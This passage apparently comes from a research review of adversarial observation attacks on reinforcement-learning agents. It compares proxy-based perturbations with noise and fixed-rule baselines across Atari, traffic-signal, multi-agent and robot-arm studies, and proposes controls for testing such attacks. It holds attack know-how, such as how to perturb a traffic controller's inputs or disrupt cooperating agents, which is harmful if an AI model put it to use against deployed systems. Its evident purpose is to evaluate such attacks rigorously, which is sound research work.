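A victim's score can collapse under attack even if the proxy contributed nothing, because random noise of the same size, or a simple rule that needs no recordings of the victim, might have done as much harm. Inkawhich and colleagues tried to rule out noise by first training their Atari victims on noisy frames. Three other studies compared attacks that used a trained imitator with simpler ones, and in each study a simpler attack did about as well in at least some tests.

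### Noise against an accurate imitator

Zhao and colleagues recorded 500 episodes of a trained agent's play and trained a model to predict its actions. The model takes in recent observations, recent actions and the current observation, and it outputs either the next action or the next ten. One of their three games was Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and observes just four numbers. On recordings they had held back, the model predicted the actions of DQN agents with high accuracy:

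| Game | Next action | Next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

They used this model to perturb the newest observation with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, projected gradient descent. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm. In Cartpole, they also attacked agents trained with A2C and with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. The gradient-based perturbations changed the actions of all three Cartpole victims more often than noise did, but in all three games they lowered the score only marginally more than noise.

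The model's gradient is probably worse than its accuracy suggests. The model also receives past actions, so if the victim tends to repeat its actions, the model could predict them without relying much on the current frame, which is the only input the attack changes.

Matching the perturbations by L2 length also let the noise change some pixels by more than a sign perturbation would. On an 84 × 84 frame, a sign perturbation of 0.01 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 both have an L2 length of about 0.84. But the largest of 7,056 Gaussian values is typically near 0.04, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.01 couldn't use that noise.

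### How more changed actions can cost so few points

Changing an action lowers the score only when the choice of action matters, and small perturbations tend to change actions when it matters little. A DQN victim's action is easiest to change when its two best actions have almost equal estimated values, which is also when switching between them reduces its estimated return the least.

In an invented Pong episode, noise changes 180 actions while the ball is far away and 20 while it is close. The proxy's perturbations change 270 and 21, respectively. They change 46% more actions in total than noise does, but only one more that could lose a point.

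Kos and Song found that perturbing about 120 frames per episode, chosen because the victim's own value estimate was high, did far more damage than perturbing about 125 evenly spaced frames. They also mapped which actions their Pong agent chose as they altered a single frame in the attack's direction and in a random one. The map was a patchwork of different actions, even after they merged actions that have the same effect. If an agent's choices are that fragmented, noise can easily cause a wrong action too.

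Zhao and colleagues noticed their attacks weakening over time. They suspect that the victim's mistakes lead it into situations missing from the recordings, where the model predicts poorly. Noise doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on a model. They also point out that an attacker who has never seen the victim take a bad action can't easily tell which bad action would hurt most.

Choosing the right wrong action can matter a great deal. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compares several white-box attacks on DQN agents, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The perturbation budgets are tiny, at 0.0005 for RoadRunner, a chase game, and 0.0002 for Pong:

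| Attack | RoadRunner score | Pong score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46,278 | 21 |
| Random noise | 44,725 | 21 |
| Push the agent away from its best action | 17,012 | −10 |
| Push it toward its lowest-valued action | 5,765 | 14 |
| Push it toward actions that a trained attacker selects | 0 | −21 |

The trained attacker uses reinforcement learning to find which actions do the most damage over a whole episode. Aiming instead for the victim's lowest-valued action worked well in RoadRunner but poorly in Pong, perhaps because that action was harder to reach with a small perturbation. An imitator's attack normally pushes the victim away from its best action, so it can change many actions without steering the victim toward harmful ones.

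Zhao and colleagues ran each attack 20 times and found large variation, depending on the state in which the attack began. The standard error of the difference between two averages is therefore √(2/20) times the standard deviation between runs, or about a third of it, so a real difference of half a standard deviation could easily go unnoticed. The experiment shows that the proxy had no large advantage over noise, but it may have had a small one.

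The evidence on changed actions comes only from Cartpole. Cartpole has just four inputs, so random signs typically achieve half of the largest possible effect, by the same arithmetic that gave 1/168 for a full Atari observation. The near-tie in Pong and Space Invaders is more surprising. Without counts of changed actions for those games, it's unclear whether the perturbations failed to transfer or changed the wrong actions.

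### Noise hurts some victims much more than others

White-box attacks on reinforcement learning agents can do far more damage than noise, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they argue that earlier attacks on these agents also barely beat it. Kos and Song had already found that the fast gradient method worked on Pong at budgets of 0.001 to 0.005, while noise did little harm up to 0.02. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested DQN, PPO and A2C agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway at budgets of up to 0.01. Noise caused no significant drop in performance, but every gradient-based attack they tried destroyed it at 0.01, except against the PPO agent in Freeway.

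The Pong victim that Zhao and colleagues attacked seems to have been unusually fragile. They report that a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.8 was enough to make it fail. Spread evenly over one frame, that is 0.8/84, or just under 0.01 per pixel if pixels run from 0 to 1. Noise did almost as well as their attack, so noise of about this size must have done serious damage. Similar noise left Tekgul and colleagues' Pong agents almost unharmed. Zhao and colleagues' Space Invaders victim needed an L2 length of at least 4.0, about 0.05 per pixel.

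This helps reconcile Zhao's near-tie with the damage that imitators did to the noise-trained Atari agents. If noise alone ruins a victim, a proxy can't add much, so a good proxy has more room to show an advantage on a victim that withstands noise. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of noise on the victim at hand rather than borrow a result from another paper, even one that used the same game and algorithm.

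Noise also does more harm when observations are small. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports results for PPO agents that control simulated robots. In Hopper, which has 11 inputs, noise cut the average reward by 34%, from 3,167 to 2,101. In Ant, which has 111, it cut the reward by only 7%, from 5,687 to 5,261, although the budget was twice as large.

### Changing an action several steps later

Zhao and colleagues did find one use for their model that they think noise cannot match. Because the model predicts ten actions ahead, an attacker can perturb the current frame to change an action several steps later, without altering any frame in between. They trained the model on recordings of a DQN agent and tested its perturbations on A2C and Rainbow agents in Space Invaders and Pong.

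At a budget of 0.3, the attack worked better on A2C than on Rainbow and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. At budgets above 0.7, it succeeded more than 70% of the time for every agent and game. These perturbations are very large, since a change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white.

The attack's goal is also easy to meet. If the victim makes a different move now, the game changes course, and the victim may act differently five steps later simply because it is in a different situation. To show that the model controls the delay, a tester would have to perturb the same frame with random signs at the same budget and compare how often the action changes at each delay. Without this comparison, the test is weak evidence that a proxy trained on one algorithm can control when a victim using another makes mistakes.

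### A traffic controller that a fixed rule misleads

Saleh and colleagues found a fixed rule that did at least as much damage as their imitator. They attacked a PPO agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated intersection based on a real one in Cologne. Vehicles wait 5.3 seconds on average under this controller, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable. The attacker can only overstate the queues in the two lanes of its own approach, by up to 10 or 20 vehicles per lane.

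The researchers trained one imitator on the attacker's own approach and another on the controller's full observation. The restricted imitator predicted the controller's choices with an accuracy of 0.79, against 0.99 for the other. They then measured average waits over eight simulated traffic patterns:

| Attack | Average wait, 10-vehicle budget | Average wait, 20-vehicle budget |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator that sees one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
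| Imitator that sees everything | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always report the largest allowed queue | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Random inflation | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

The less accurate imitator was almost as damaging as the accurate one. Saleh and colleagues formally tested whether the two differed by less than 2 seconds. The test did not establish this at either budget, so they call the attacks comparable rather than equivalent. Always reporting the largest queue needs no model and no knowledge of what the lights are doing.

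A little algebra explains why the imitator adds almost nothing. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the amounts added to the two queues, each between 0 and b, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to them. Over a short distance,

change in loss ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂

The best attack sets each δ to b if its gradient is positive and to 0 if it is negative, so the attacker has only two yes-or-no decisions to make. The purpose of a traffic controller suggests yes to both, because a longer reported queue should attract more green time. The attacker's approach did receive more, going from 46% of the green time normally to 66% under the ten-vehicle attack. When both answers are yes, the imitator can only reproduce the fixed rule of setting both δs to b. An attacker who can move 28,224 pixel values up or down has no such obvious rule to follow.

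Saleh and colleagues suggest that random inflation did worse because it spreads the budget instead of concentrating it, but its smaller average size may explain most of the difference. If it draws each false queue evenly between zero and the maximum, a 20-vehicle budget adds an average of 10 vehicles per lane. Random inflation with that budget produced a wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from adding a constant 10. A random attack used as a check therefore needs to match the average size of the attack it is compared with.

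The restrictions on what the attacker could alter limited the damage far more than its ignorance of the controller did. In a separate comparison at the ten-vehicle budget, the imitator raised the average wait to 16.4 seconds, and a white-box attack, which used the victim's own gradients, raised it to 17.0 under the same restrictions. When the white-box attacker could change all 16 inputs in either direction, the wait rose to 56.4 seconds. A proxy might be more useful to an attacker with that much freedom, since 16 inputs allow 65,536 combinations of signs, but the comparison did not test a proxy without the restrictions.

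The researchers still think the imitator is useful for choosing whether to delay everyone or favour the attacker's own approach, but their results offer little support for this. Under the fixed rule, vehicles on the attacker's approach waited 2.1 seconds while those on the other approaches waited 18.3, so the attacker can favour its own approach without any model. However, the imitator attacked on 77% of steps instead of all of them, which might make it harder to notice.

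Saleh and colleagues also contradict themselves about how many controllers they tested. In the results, they report repeating the imitator attack on five independently trained controllers, whose average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds at the ten-vehicle budget. In the limitations, they write that all results come from a single trained controller and leave tests on others to a later version. If the five-controller result is genuine, the main victim was more vulnerable than any of the five, whose waits under attack ranged from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds. Either way, they do not report how the fixed rule performed on the other controllers.

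### Disrupting a team without copying any agent

An attacker can disrupt cooperating agents without predicting their actions. Andam and colleagues reason that teammates must perceive a situation in the same way to coordinate. In a battle, for example, agents often concentrate their fire on the weakest enemy, which fails if each perceives a different enemy as the weakest.

Their Misalign attack trains a network f to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from the observations of its teammates, written o₋ᵢ. For n agents, training minimises

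L(o) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

During the attack, the network stays fixed and the attacker searches for perturbations that make this error as large as possible:

L(o + δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ + δ₋ᵢ) − (oᵢ + δᵢ)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The search takes ten gradient steps of size ε/10. The attacker trains a network, but not as a substitute for a victim's policy, and the attack does not rely on perturbations transferring from one policy to another.

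The Hadamard attack doesn't read the observations at all. It uses a matrix H with one row per agent, in which every entry is +1 or −1 and any two rows have a dot product of zero. The perturbations are

δ = εH

Two rows with a zero dot product agree in exactly half their positions. For four agents with four inputs each, the rows could be (+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −), (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, −, +). The construction requires the number of perturbed inputs to be a power of two, so with 15 inputs per agent the attack perturbs 8 and leaves the other 7 unchanged.

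In a simple example adapted from the paper, two agents have to catch a target together, and each observes its coordinates. The target is at (4, 4) and ε is 0.5.

| Attack | First agent observes | Second agent observes | Squared distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 0 |
| Hadamard | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 3.5) | 1 |
| Misalign, if it finds the maximum | (4.5, 4.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | 2 |
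| Random signs | Varies | Varies | 1 on average |

Here, the best prediction of one agent's observation is its teammate's observation, so the Misalign loss equals the squared distance in the last column, and the attack pushes the two agents in opposite directions. With a perfect predictor, the gradient would be zero at the start, but a real predictor is always slightly off. The Hadamard attack pushes agents in perpendicular directions instead, because three or more agents can't all move opposite to one another.

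Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks. They compared the attacks with an imitator and with a strong noise baseline, the most damaging of five kinds of noise at each budget.

| Tasks | Number | New attacks against the imitator | Hadamard against noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food gathering | 10 | At least one matched or beat it in 6 | Better |
| Warehouse robots | 6 | Close to it in 5 | Better |
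| StarCraft battles | 6 | Misalign beat it at many budgets in 5 | Little or no better in 3 |

In two of the StarCraft scenarios, Misalign was almost as effective as a white-box attack. It was less effective when each agent could see only a small area, because teammates' observations then have less in common and are harder to predict. Hadamard matched or beat it in several of those tasks.

It isn't clear why Hadamard beats noise. In the two-agent example, random signs produce the same disagreement on average. In longer observations, random sign patterns are already nearly perpendicular. With 64 inputs, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√64, or 0.125, in size. Hadamard may do better because it is persistent. If each agent keeps the same row of H throughout the episode, the attack always pushes it the same way, whereas fresh random signs push it a different way at each step.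 One of the five kinds of noise does change slowly, but it drifts toward the same upward shift for every agent. Testing a random sign pattern drawn once for each agent and then held fixed would separate the effect of persistence from that of exact perpendicularity.

Reading the observations also helps an attacker choose which agents to attack. Andam and colleagues used the Misalign network to find the agents whose observations were easiest to predict, then applied Hadamard perturbations only to those agents. Compared with choosing agents at random, this lowered the team's return by an average of 11.5 percentage points more in food gathering and about 6 more in the other two groups. The extra drop ranged from 58 points in one food-gathering case to slightly negative in others.

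### The controls a test needs

A tester can run most of the necessary controls with the attack's existing setup. The table lists the four most useful ones.

| Control | How to construct it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Change each input by a random amount between −ε and ε | Whether ordinary disturbances already harm the victim |
| Random signs | Change each input by +ε or −ε with equal probability | Whether the direction of the attack matters |
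| Fixed rule | Apply a change chosen in advance, such as darkening every pixel by ε | Whether the attacker needed the recordings |
| White-box reference | Use the victim's own gradient under the same restrictions | How much damage was possible |

Uniform noise is too weak to serve as the only baseline. Its values have a root-mean-square of ε/√3, so its L2 norm is only 58% as large as that of a fast gradient sign perturbation with the same ε. Random-sign noise, which adds or subtracts ε at random for each value, matches the attack in both L2 and L∞ norm. *SAJA* (2025), another study of attacks on teams of agents, uses random signs at the full budget for this or a similar reason, and Andam and colleagues include them among their five kinds of noise. For an L2 budget, the equivalent control is a random direction scaled to length ε.

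The tester should measure the size of each perturbation after clipping, because clipping removes any change that would make a black pixel darker. In the Pong example that Zhao and colleagues show, the perturbation changes pixels by at most 0.01 and has an L2 length of 0.62. The length would have been 0.84 if every pixel had changed by the full 0.01. The comparison is unfair if clipping shrinks the noise more than it shrinks the attack's perturbation.

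#### Choosing a fixed rule

The fixed rule should be the best one that someone who knows the task but has never observed the victim could think of. In a system with a few meaningful inputs, like the traffic controller, the rule could be as simple as pushing each input in its most harmful direction. In an Atari game, it could be to darken the whole frame, which is also exactly what a psychic's attack does if the psychic has learned only to copy the newest frame.

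A fixed pattern can be a powerful attack. Tekgul and colleagues used a victim's weights and one recorded episode to compute a single pattern, which they added to every frame. At a budget of 0.01, it turned a DQN agent's 21-point wins in Pong into losses of about 20 points. Kos and Song found that recomputing their perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between was as effective as recomputing it every frame.

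Both of these attacks used the victim's own network, so they don't show that a fixed pattern from a proxy would work. A tester can test this by averaging the proxy's gradients over the recordings and applying the sign of the result to every frame. If that does as much damage as the full attack, the attacker doesn't have to read each frame in time to respond to it, which makes the attack easier to carry out.

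#### Choosing a white-box reference

The white-box reference should be tested under the same limits as the proxy. Comparing the traffic imitator only with the unrestricted 56.4-second attack would have made the imitator look weak, although it nearly matched the best gradient-based result under the same limits. An unrestricted attack is still worth reporting separately because it shows how much the limits protect the victim.

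For a PPO victim, the reference attack should target the action probabilities rather than the value estimate. Tekgul and colleagues attacked PPO agents in two simulated walking tasks by lowering the victims' own value estimates. They needed budgets of at least 0.2 to fool the agents effectively, and they note that a lower value doesn't necessarily make the agent choose a worse action. This may help explain why assessors did less damage than imitators in Atari games.

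*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences that deals mainly with image classifiers, recommends checking that white-box attacks beat both transferred attacks and random noise. If they don't, the white-box attacks are probably faulty. The guide also advises against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone, so a tester should include at least one stronger white-box attack. The tester should not use any of these results to choose the proxy's settings.

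#### Measuring changed actions and lost reward

To count changed actions, the tester gives the frozen victim both the clean and the perturbed version of each observation during the attacked run and compares its choices. Comparing the attacked run with a separate clean episode doesn't work, because the two runs soon reach different states. Actions with the same effect should count as one. If the victim samples its actions, the tester should compare the action probabilities, since two samples can differ even when the observation hasn't changed.

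The number of changed actions and the lost reward are most useful together. If the proxy's perturbations change more of the victim's actions than random signs do but don't reduce its reward any further, they transfer but come at the wrong moments or cause harmless mistakes. If they change no more actions but reduce the reward further, the mistakes they cause are more harmful. If they match random signs on both measures, the test gives no evidence that the proxy contributed anything.

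Reward can also fail to reflect some kinds of harm. In one food-gathering task, Andam and colleagues' Misalign attack at its largest budget made episodes 286% longer. A team that eventually collects the food may still get much of its reward, even though it used far more time and energy.

A single ratio can summarise how much the proxy added:

(score under the strongest control − score under the proxy) / (score under the strongest control − score under the white-box reference)

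The strongest control is the noise or fixed-rule control that did the most damage. Suppose a Pong victim normally wins by 20 points. Random signs reduce this to 18, a fixed rule to 15, the proxy to −5 and the white-box reference to −19. The proxy then did (15 + 5) / (15 + 19), or 59%, of the extra damage that the white-box reference did beyond the fixed rule. A negative ratio means a simpler method did more damage than the proxy. The ratio is meaningless if the strongest control does as much damage as the reference, which happened with the fixed rule on the traffic controller.

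The tester should calculate the ratio at several budgets, because attacks differ only when the budget is large enough to have an effect but not so large that every attack ruins the score. Running every attack from the same set of starting conditions removes some of the variation that made Zhao and colleagues' comparison hard to interpret. The same controls are useful for attacks built from recorded demonstrations, such as the one by Fan and colleagues.

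Two variations on the proxy's perturbation take little compute and can help explain a positive result. The first reverses the perturbation's sign, which should make it much less harmful because the reversed step lowers the loss that the attack is meant to raise. If both versions do equal damage, the perturbation may target sensitive pixels without changing them in the right direction. The second applies each perturbation to a frame from a different part of the game. If the damage stays the same, the attack doesn't depend on what is on the screen, and a fixed pattern might replace it.

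## When the proxy and the victim use different algorithms

A snooping attacker usually doesn't know which algorithm trained the victim, and couldn't run that algorithm without an environment anyway. Its proxy therefore almost always learns in a different way from the victim. Several studies report that perturbations transfer "across algorithms", but two models can differ in at least six ways:

- the learning rule, such as DQN's updates to action values or PPO's updates to action probabilities
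- the loss that training minimises
- the output, such as action values, action probabilities or a predicted frame
- the network's architecture
- the training run, including the random starting weights
- the source of the data, such as the model's own play, another agent's play or human demonstrations

Switching from DQN to PPO changes the learning rule, the loss and the output. It also changes the training data, because each agent learns from its own play. An experiment that combines all these differences can show that an attack still works despite them, but not which one weakened it.

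In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) applied perturbations from ordinary Atari agents to agents trained to resist attack. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) guessed a victim's algorithm before copying it. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared closely related agents that learn a model of their environment.

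The table shows how the model that supplied the gradients differed from the victim. It has no column for the training run because the training run differed in every case.

| Experiment | Learning rule | Loss | Output | Network | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir, two DQN networks | Same | Same | Same | Similar | Same stored experience |
| Huang and colleagues, same algorithm | Same | Same | Same | Same | Each agent's own play |
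| Huang and colleagues, different algorithms | Different | Different | Different if one is DQN | Same | Each agent's own play |
| Korkmaz | Same | Different | Same | Not stated | Each agent's own play |
| Zhang, Tan and colleagues | Mostly the same | Different | Same | Same size and general design | Each agent's own play |
| Kalra and colleagues | Supervised learning throughout | Different | Different | Same image encoder, otherwise different | Same demonstrations |
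| Chen and colleagues, different algorithms | Different | Different | Different if one is DQN | Library defaults | Each agent's own play |
| Behzadan and Hsu | Similar for DQN victims only | Different | Same for DQN victims only | Not stated | Victim's play plus the imitator's own |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, proxies | Different | Different | Similar for the imitator only | Different | Victim's play |

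### Transfer between agents trained in the same game

The idea that attacks transfer across reinforcement learning algorithms goes back to Huang and colleagues. They trained agents to play Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command using DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update can change the policy. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum.

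They then computed perturbations on one agent, applied them to another and averaged the victim's score over ten episodes. Perturbations computed on the victim itself did the most damage. Those from another agent trained with the same algorithm did less, and those from an agent trained with a different algorithm did the least. In most games the cross-algorithm attacks still lowered scores significantly, especially at larger budgets. The paper presents these results only as curves.

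All the agents used the same network architecture, so it can't explain why same-algorithm attacks did better. The amount of training might explain it, since the TRPO and A3C agents each played 200 million steps, while the DQN agents trained for two days with no step count given. TRPO and A3C both learn action probabilities, so perturbations might transfer better between them than to DQN, but readers can't check this because the curves don't show which algorithm each perturbation came from. In Seaquest, only one A3C agent met the score requirement, which left no second A3C agent for a same-algorithm test.

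Under an L1 budget, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, cross-algorithm attacks did almost as much damage as white-box ones for most games and algorithms. At ε = 0.001, the budget was 0.001 × 28,224 ≈ 28, enough to change 28 pixel values from black to white. On one Pong frame, the attack drew a false ball below the real one, which would probably mislead any agent that follows the ball, however it learned to play. A tester who wants to measure the effect of the algorithm should therefore use an L∞ or L2 budget, and add an L1 attack to look for the worst damage.

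### Separating similarity from fragility

DQN agents were also more susceptible to white-box attacks in this study. A transferred attack may therefore harm a DQN victim more because the victim is fragile, even if the proxy's gradient is a poor match for the victim's.

A short calculation separates the two effects. Let m be the victim's lead, the score of its best action minus the score of the runner-up, and let g be the gradient of that lead. If the lead changes in a roughly straight line, a white-box L2 attack erases it at a budget of m / ‖g‖₂. Suppose a perturbation from another model has a cosine of ρ with the direction that shrinks the lead fastest. It then needs a budget of

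ε ≈ (m / ‖g‖₂) / ρ

The first factor measures the victim's fragility, and ρ measures how well the two models agree. Swapping the source and the victim leaves ρ unchanged. If attacks from A to B work much better than attacks from B to A, the likely cause is curvature, which the linear approximation leaves out, or a difference in fragility between the two models.

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that, in Hopper, 98% of the states that made a PPO controller fail also made an A2C controller fail, but only 13% of the states that made the A2C controller fail also made the PPO controller fail. Random changes made the A2C controller fail about three times as often as the PPO one (1.29% of trials against 0.41%), so its fragility may explain part of the difference. These results apply only loosely to snooping, because the attack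 moved the robot itself instead of falsifying its observations, and it queried the victim.

A tester can correct for a victim's fragility by dividing the budget a proxy attack needs by the budget a white-box attack needs to do the same damage. Suppose a DQN victim's score falls halfway to random play at a budget of 0.002 under a white-box attack and 0.006 under a proxy attack. For a PPO victim, the budgets are 0.008 and 0.016. The proxy attack needs three times the white-box budget against the DQN victim but only twice against the PPO victim, so the proxy matches the PPO victim better, even though it can harm the DQN victim with a smaller change.

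### Proxies that don't choose actions

Snooping is a harder case than transfer between DQN and PPO agents, whose outputs have more in common than they seem to. An action value can be split into the value of the state and the advantage of the action, Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a). With action values as the scores, the imitator's gradient formula becomes

∇ₓJ = Σₖ≠ₐ pₖ ∇ₓ(Qₖ − Qₐ) = Σₖ≠ₐ pₖ ∇ₓ(Aₖ − Aₐ)

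The state value is the same for every action, so it cancels. An attack on either kind of agent thus depends only on how the observation changes the actions' relative scores.

The assessor predicts V(s), which cancels when actions are compared, and the psychic predicts pixels and doesn't score actions. Perturbations from both still lowered the game scores of DQN and PPO victims in Inkawhich and colleagues' Atari tests. This is good evidence that attacks can transfer between models with different objectives and outputs.

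The DQN and PPO results don't show that the victim's algorithm is irrelevant. Inkawhich and colleagues trained each proxy on play by the victim it would attack, so the victim, the recordings and the proxy all differ between the two sets of results. Their surrogates used the same algorithm as the victim, so they don't test whether the algorithm matters either. Zhao and colleagues came closer by using a model of a DQN agent to attack A2C and Rainbow agents, but they didn't include a noise control.

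### One kind of imitator against three kinds of victim

Behzadan and Hsu kept the imitator's algorithm fixed and changed the victim's. Their imitator learned action values from recordings of DQN, A2C and PPO2 agents (PPO2 is an implementation of PPO) playing CartPole. Its loss combined one-step and ten-step Q-learning errors, a penalty on large weights and an imitation term:

J_E = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

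Here a_E is the victim's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for the other. The term is zero only when the imitator's value for the victim's action is at least 0.8 higher than its value for the other. If those values are 3.5 and 3.0, the term is (3.0 + 0.8) − 3.5 = 0.3.

Calculating the Q-learning errors requires the victim's rewards, and the attacker also had a copy of the environment, so this was not a strict snooping attack. The table gives the number of successful transfers (changed actions) per 500-step episode, averaged over 100 episodes.

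| Victim | 5,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 174 | 113 | 75 |

With 5,000 observations, attacks crafted on the imitator changed the action on about a third of the steps for every victim. Sharing a learning rule with the proxy did not consistently make the DQN victim the easiest target. With the most data, attacks transferred to it only one more time per episode than to PPO2, and with less data they transferred to it least often.

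These numbers are not enough to rank the algorithms, though, because each number appears to come from a single imitator. For the A2C victim, halving the recordings from 5,000 to 2,500 reduced transfers by only 3%, but cutting them to 1,000 reduced transfers by another 86%, a drop that one badly trained imitator could cause.

The counts also don't include how many perturbations were tried on the victim. The researchers showed the victim a perturbation only when they had found one that worked on the imitator. The 175 transfers would be a success rate of 88% if they found one at 200 of the 500 steps, but only 35% if they found one at every step. There could have been only 3 transfers against DQN because few perturbations worked on the imitator. The researchers also didn't compare the perturbations with random noise, and the counts don't show how much reward the victims lost.

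CartPole makes transfer unusually easy because it has only two actions. The gradient in the formula above therefore has a single term, so the two models can't differ in which alternative action matters most. The imitator only has to learn which inputs favour left over right.

The perturbation limits were also loose. The paper gives a step size of 0.01 and "perturbation boundaries" of −5 and 5, while a CartPole episode ends once the pole leans more than about 0.21 radians. The paper doesn't make clear whether the boundaries apply to the perturbation or only clip the altered observation. If they apply to the perturbation and the attack repeats its step, it could produce physically impossible angles. If they only clip the observation, each input changes by 0.01.

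The same paper's other attack reduced the victims' scores by 478 to 491 points per episode with only 6 to 11 perturbations. That attack assumes that every perturbation produces the intended action, so its results don't measure transfer.

### Robot policies that learned from the same demonstrations

Kalra, Patil and colleagues, in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, put same-algorithm attacks, cross-algorithm attacks and random noise side by side. Their victims control a robot arm and learned from human demonstrations with five algorithms:

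- Plain behaviour cloning predicts one action and minimises its squared error.
- LSTM-GMM remembers past observations and predicts a mixture of likely actions.
- Implicit behaviour cloning scores candidate actions and picks the best.
- Diffusion Policy starts from a random action and gradually removes the noise.
- VQ-BeT predicts codes that a decoder turns into actions.

For each source policy, the researchers computed one pattern that changed each pixel by at most 0.0625, and added it to every frame the victim saw. The table gives the victims' success rates at moving a soda can between bins. It omits implicit behaviour cloning, which succeeded only 2% of the time without an attack.

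| Victim | Random noise | Pattern from the same algorithm | Patterns from the other four algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 72% | 2% | 1% to 47% |
| LSTM-GMM | 83% | 48% | 11% to 57% |
| Diffusion Policy | 99% | 0% | 31% to 88% |
| VQ-BeT | 93% | 30% | 50% to 91% |

Attacks usually worked better when the surrogate and the victim used the same algorithm, but the choice of surrogate also mattered a lot. The pattern from Diffusion Policy hurt LSTM-GMM far more than a pattern from another LSTM-GMM policy did. A tester therefore can't assume that a same-algorithm surrogate produces the strongest transfer attack.

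Transfer was also much stronger in one direction than the other. In a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, the pattern from Diffusion Policy cut the success rate of plain behaviour cloning to 4%. The reverse attack left Diffusion Policy at 93%, close to its 96% under noise.

A policy that was bad at the task could still be a useful source for an attack. Implicit behaviour cloning never completed the nut task in the unattacked tests, yet its attack pattern cut LSTM-GMM's success rate to 1%, compared with 41% under noise. An attacker's proxy might also play badly and still supply harmful gradients.

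Random noise alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the drop behind the headline 88% reduction in the cube-lifting task. The attack cut LSTM-GMM from 95% to 11%, while noise cut it to 41%.

All five algorithms used the same type of image encoder and learned from the same demonstrations, which the attacker also used to compute the patterns. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the patterns transfer because of shared visual features, similar architectures, similar losses or similar behaviour. A snooping proxy has a different network from the victim and may have fewer of these similarities to it.

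### Experiments that change fewer things

Zhang, Tan and colleagues come closest to changing only the training loss. They attacked four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a compact model of their environment and use it to predict the results of their actions. The agents had the same size, training budget and hyperparameters, and differed mainly in how they learned to represent images. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, perturbations from the Dreamer-InfoNCE agent produced an average "transfer drop" of 0.76 to 0.77 on the other three agents, compared with 0.55 to 0.56 for perturbations from the original Dreamer.

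The choice of proxy therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of victim, but this is one task, and an unusual training run could have produced the difference. The study omits results for proxies and victims that use the same algorithm. It also measures the drop in score relative to a fixed maximum of 1,000 points, so an agent that scored 900 without any attack would already show a drop of 0.10.

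Lowering the source's value estimate was one of the two attacks that transferred best, but the assessor's results in Atari were weaker. A Dreamer agent uses the same internal features to estimate value and choose actions, whereas an assessor has to learn its own features from recordings.

In Korkmaz's experiment, the proxy and the victims all used Q-learning but had different training losses. The proxy was a double DQN agent, a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and the victims had trained with the defence that Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020. Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale where 0% means the normal score and 100% means the score from always choosing the worst action. Adding a single direction, computed from one frame, to every frame the victim saw caused damage of 100% in Pong, 76% in BankHeist and 40% in RoadRunner. Gaussian noise of the same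 magnitude caused between 2% and 6%.

A direction from an agent trained on a different game, CrazyClimber, reduced the RoadRunner victim's score by 55%, more than the direction from an agent trained on RoadRunner did. Some transfer may therefore depend on sensitivities common to networks trained on Atari games, and hardly on the algorithm. A snooping test could add a control that uses a perturbation from an agent trained on an unrelated game. If this perturbation does as much damage as the proxy's, the attacker gained little from the recordings.

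Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker should first identify the victim's algorithm. They trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms, then trained a classifier to recognise the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. In CartPole, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They split the sequences into training and test sets at random, so some test sequences may have come from agents the classifier had trained on. Its average accuracy was still 72% to 80% on agents with changed learning rates, training lengths or networks.

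They then copied Pong victims using the matching algorithm, and perturbations from these copies transferred better than those from agents trained with other algorithms. But only the copies had learned to imitate the victim, so imitation alone could explain the advantage. An eavesdropper in SA could record the necessary actions, but a strict one couldn't train the 250 agents used to train the classifier.

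### A test that isolates the victim's algorithm

No study published by October 2026 appears to have changed only the victim's algorithm in a snooping attack. A tester could do so as follows:

1. Train at least three victims with each algorithm, using the same network and the same amount of play.
2. Record the same number of steps from each victim and save the recordings.
3. Train at least three proxies on each recording, from different random starting weights.
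4. Attack every victim with every proxy, using the same budgets and starting conditions.

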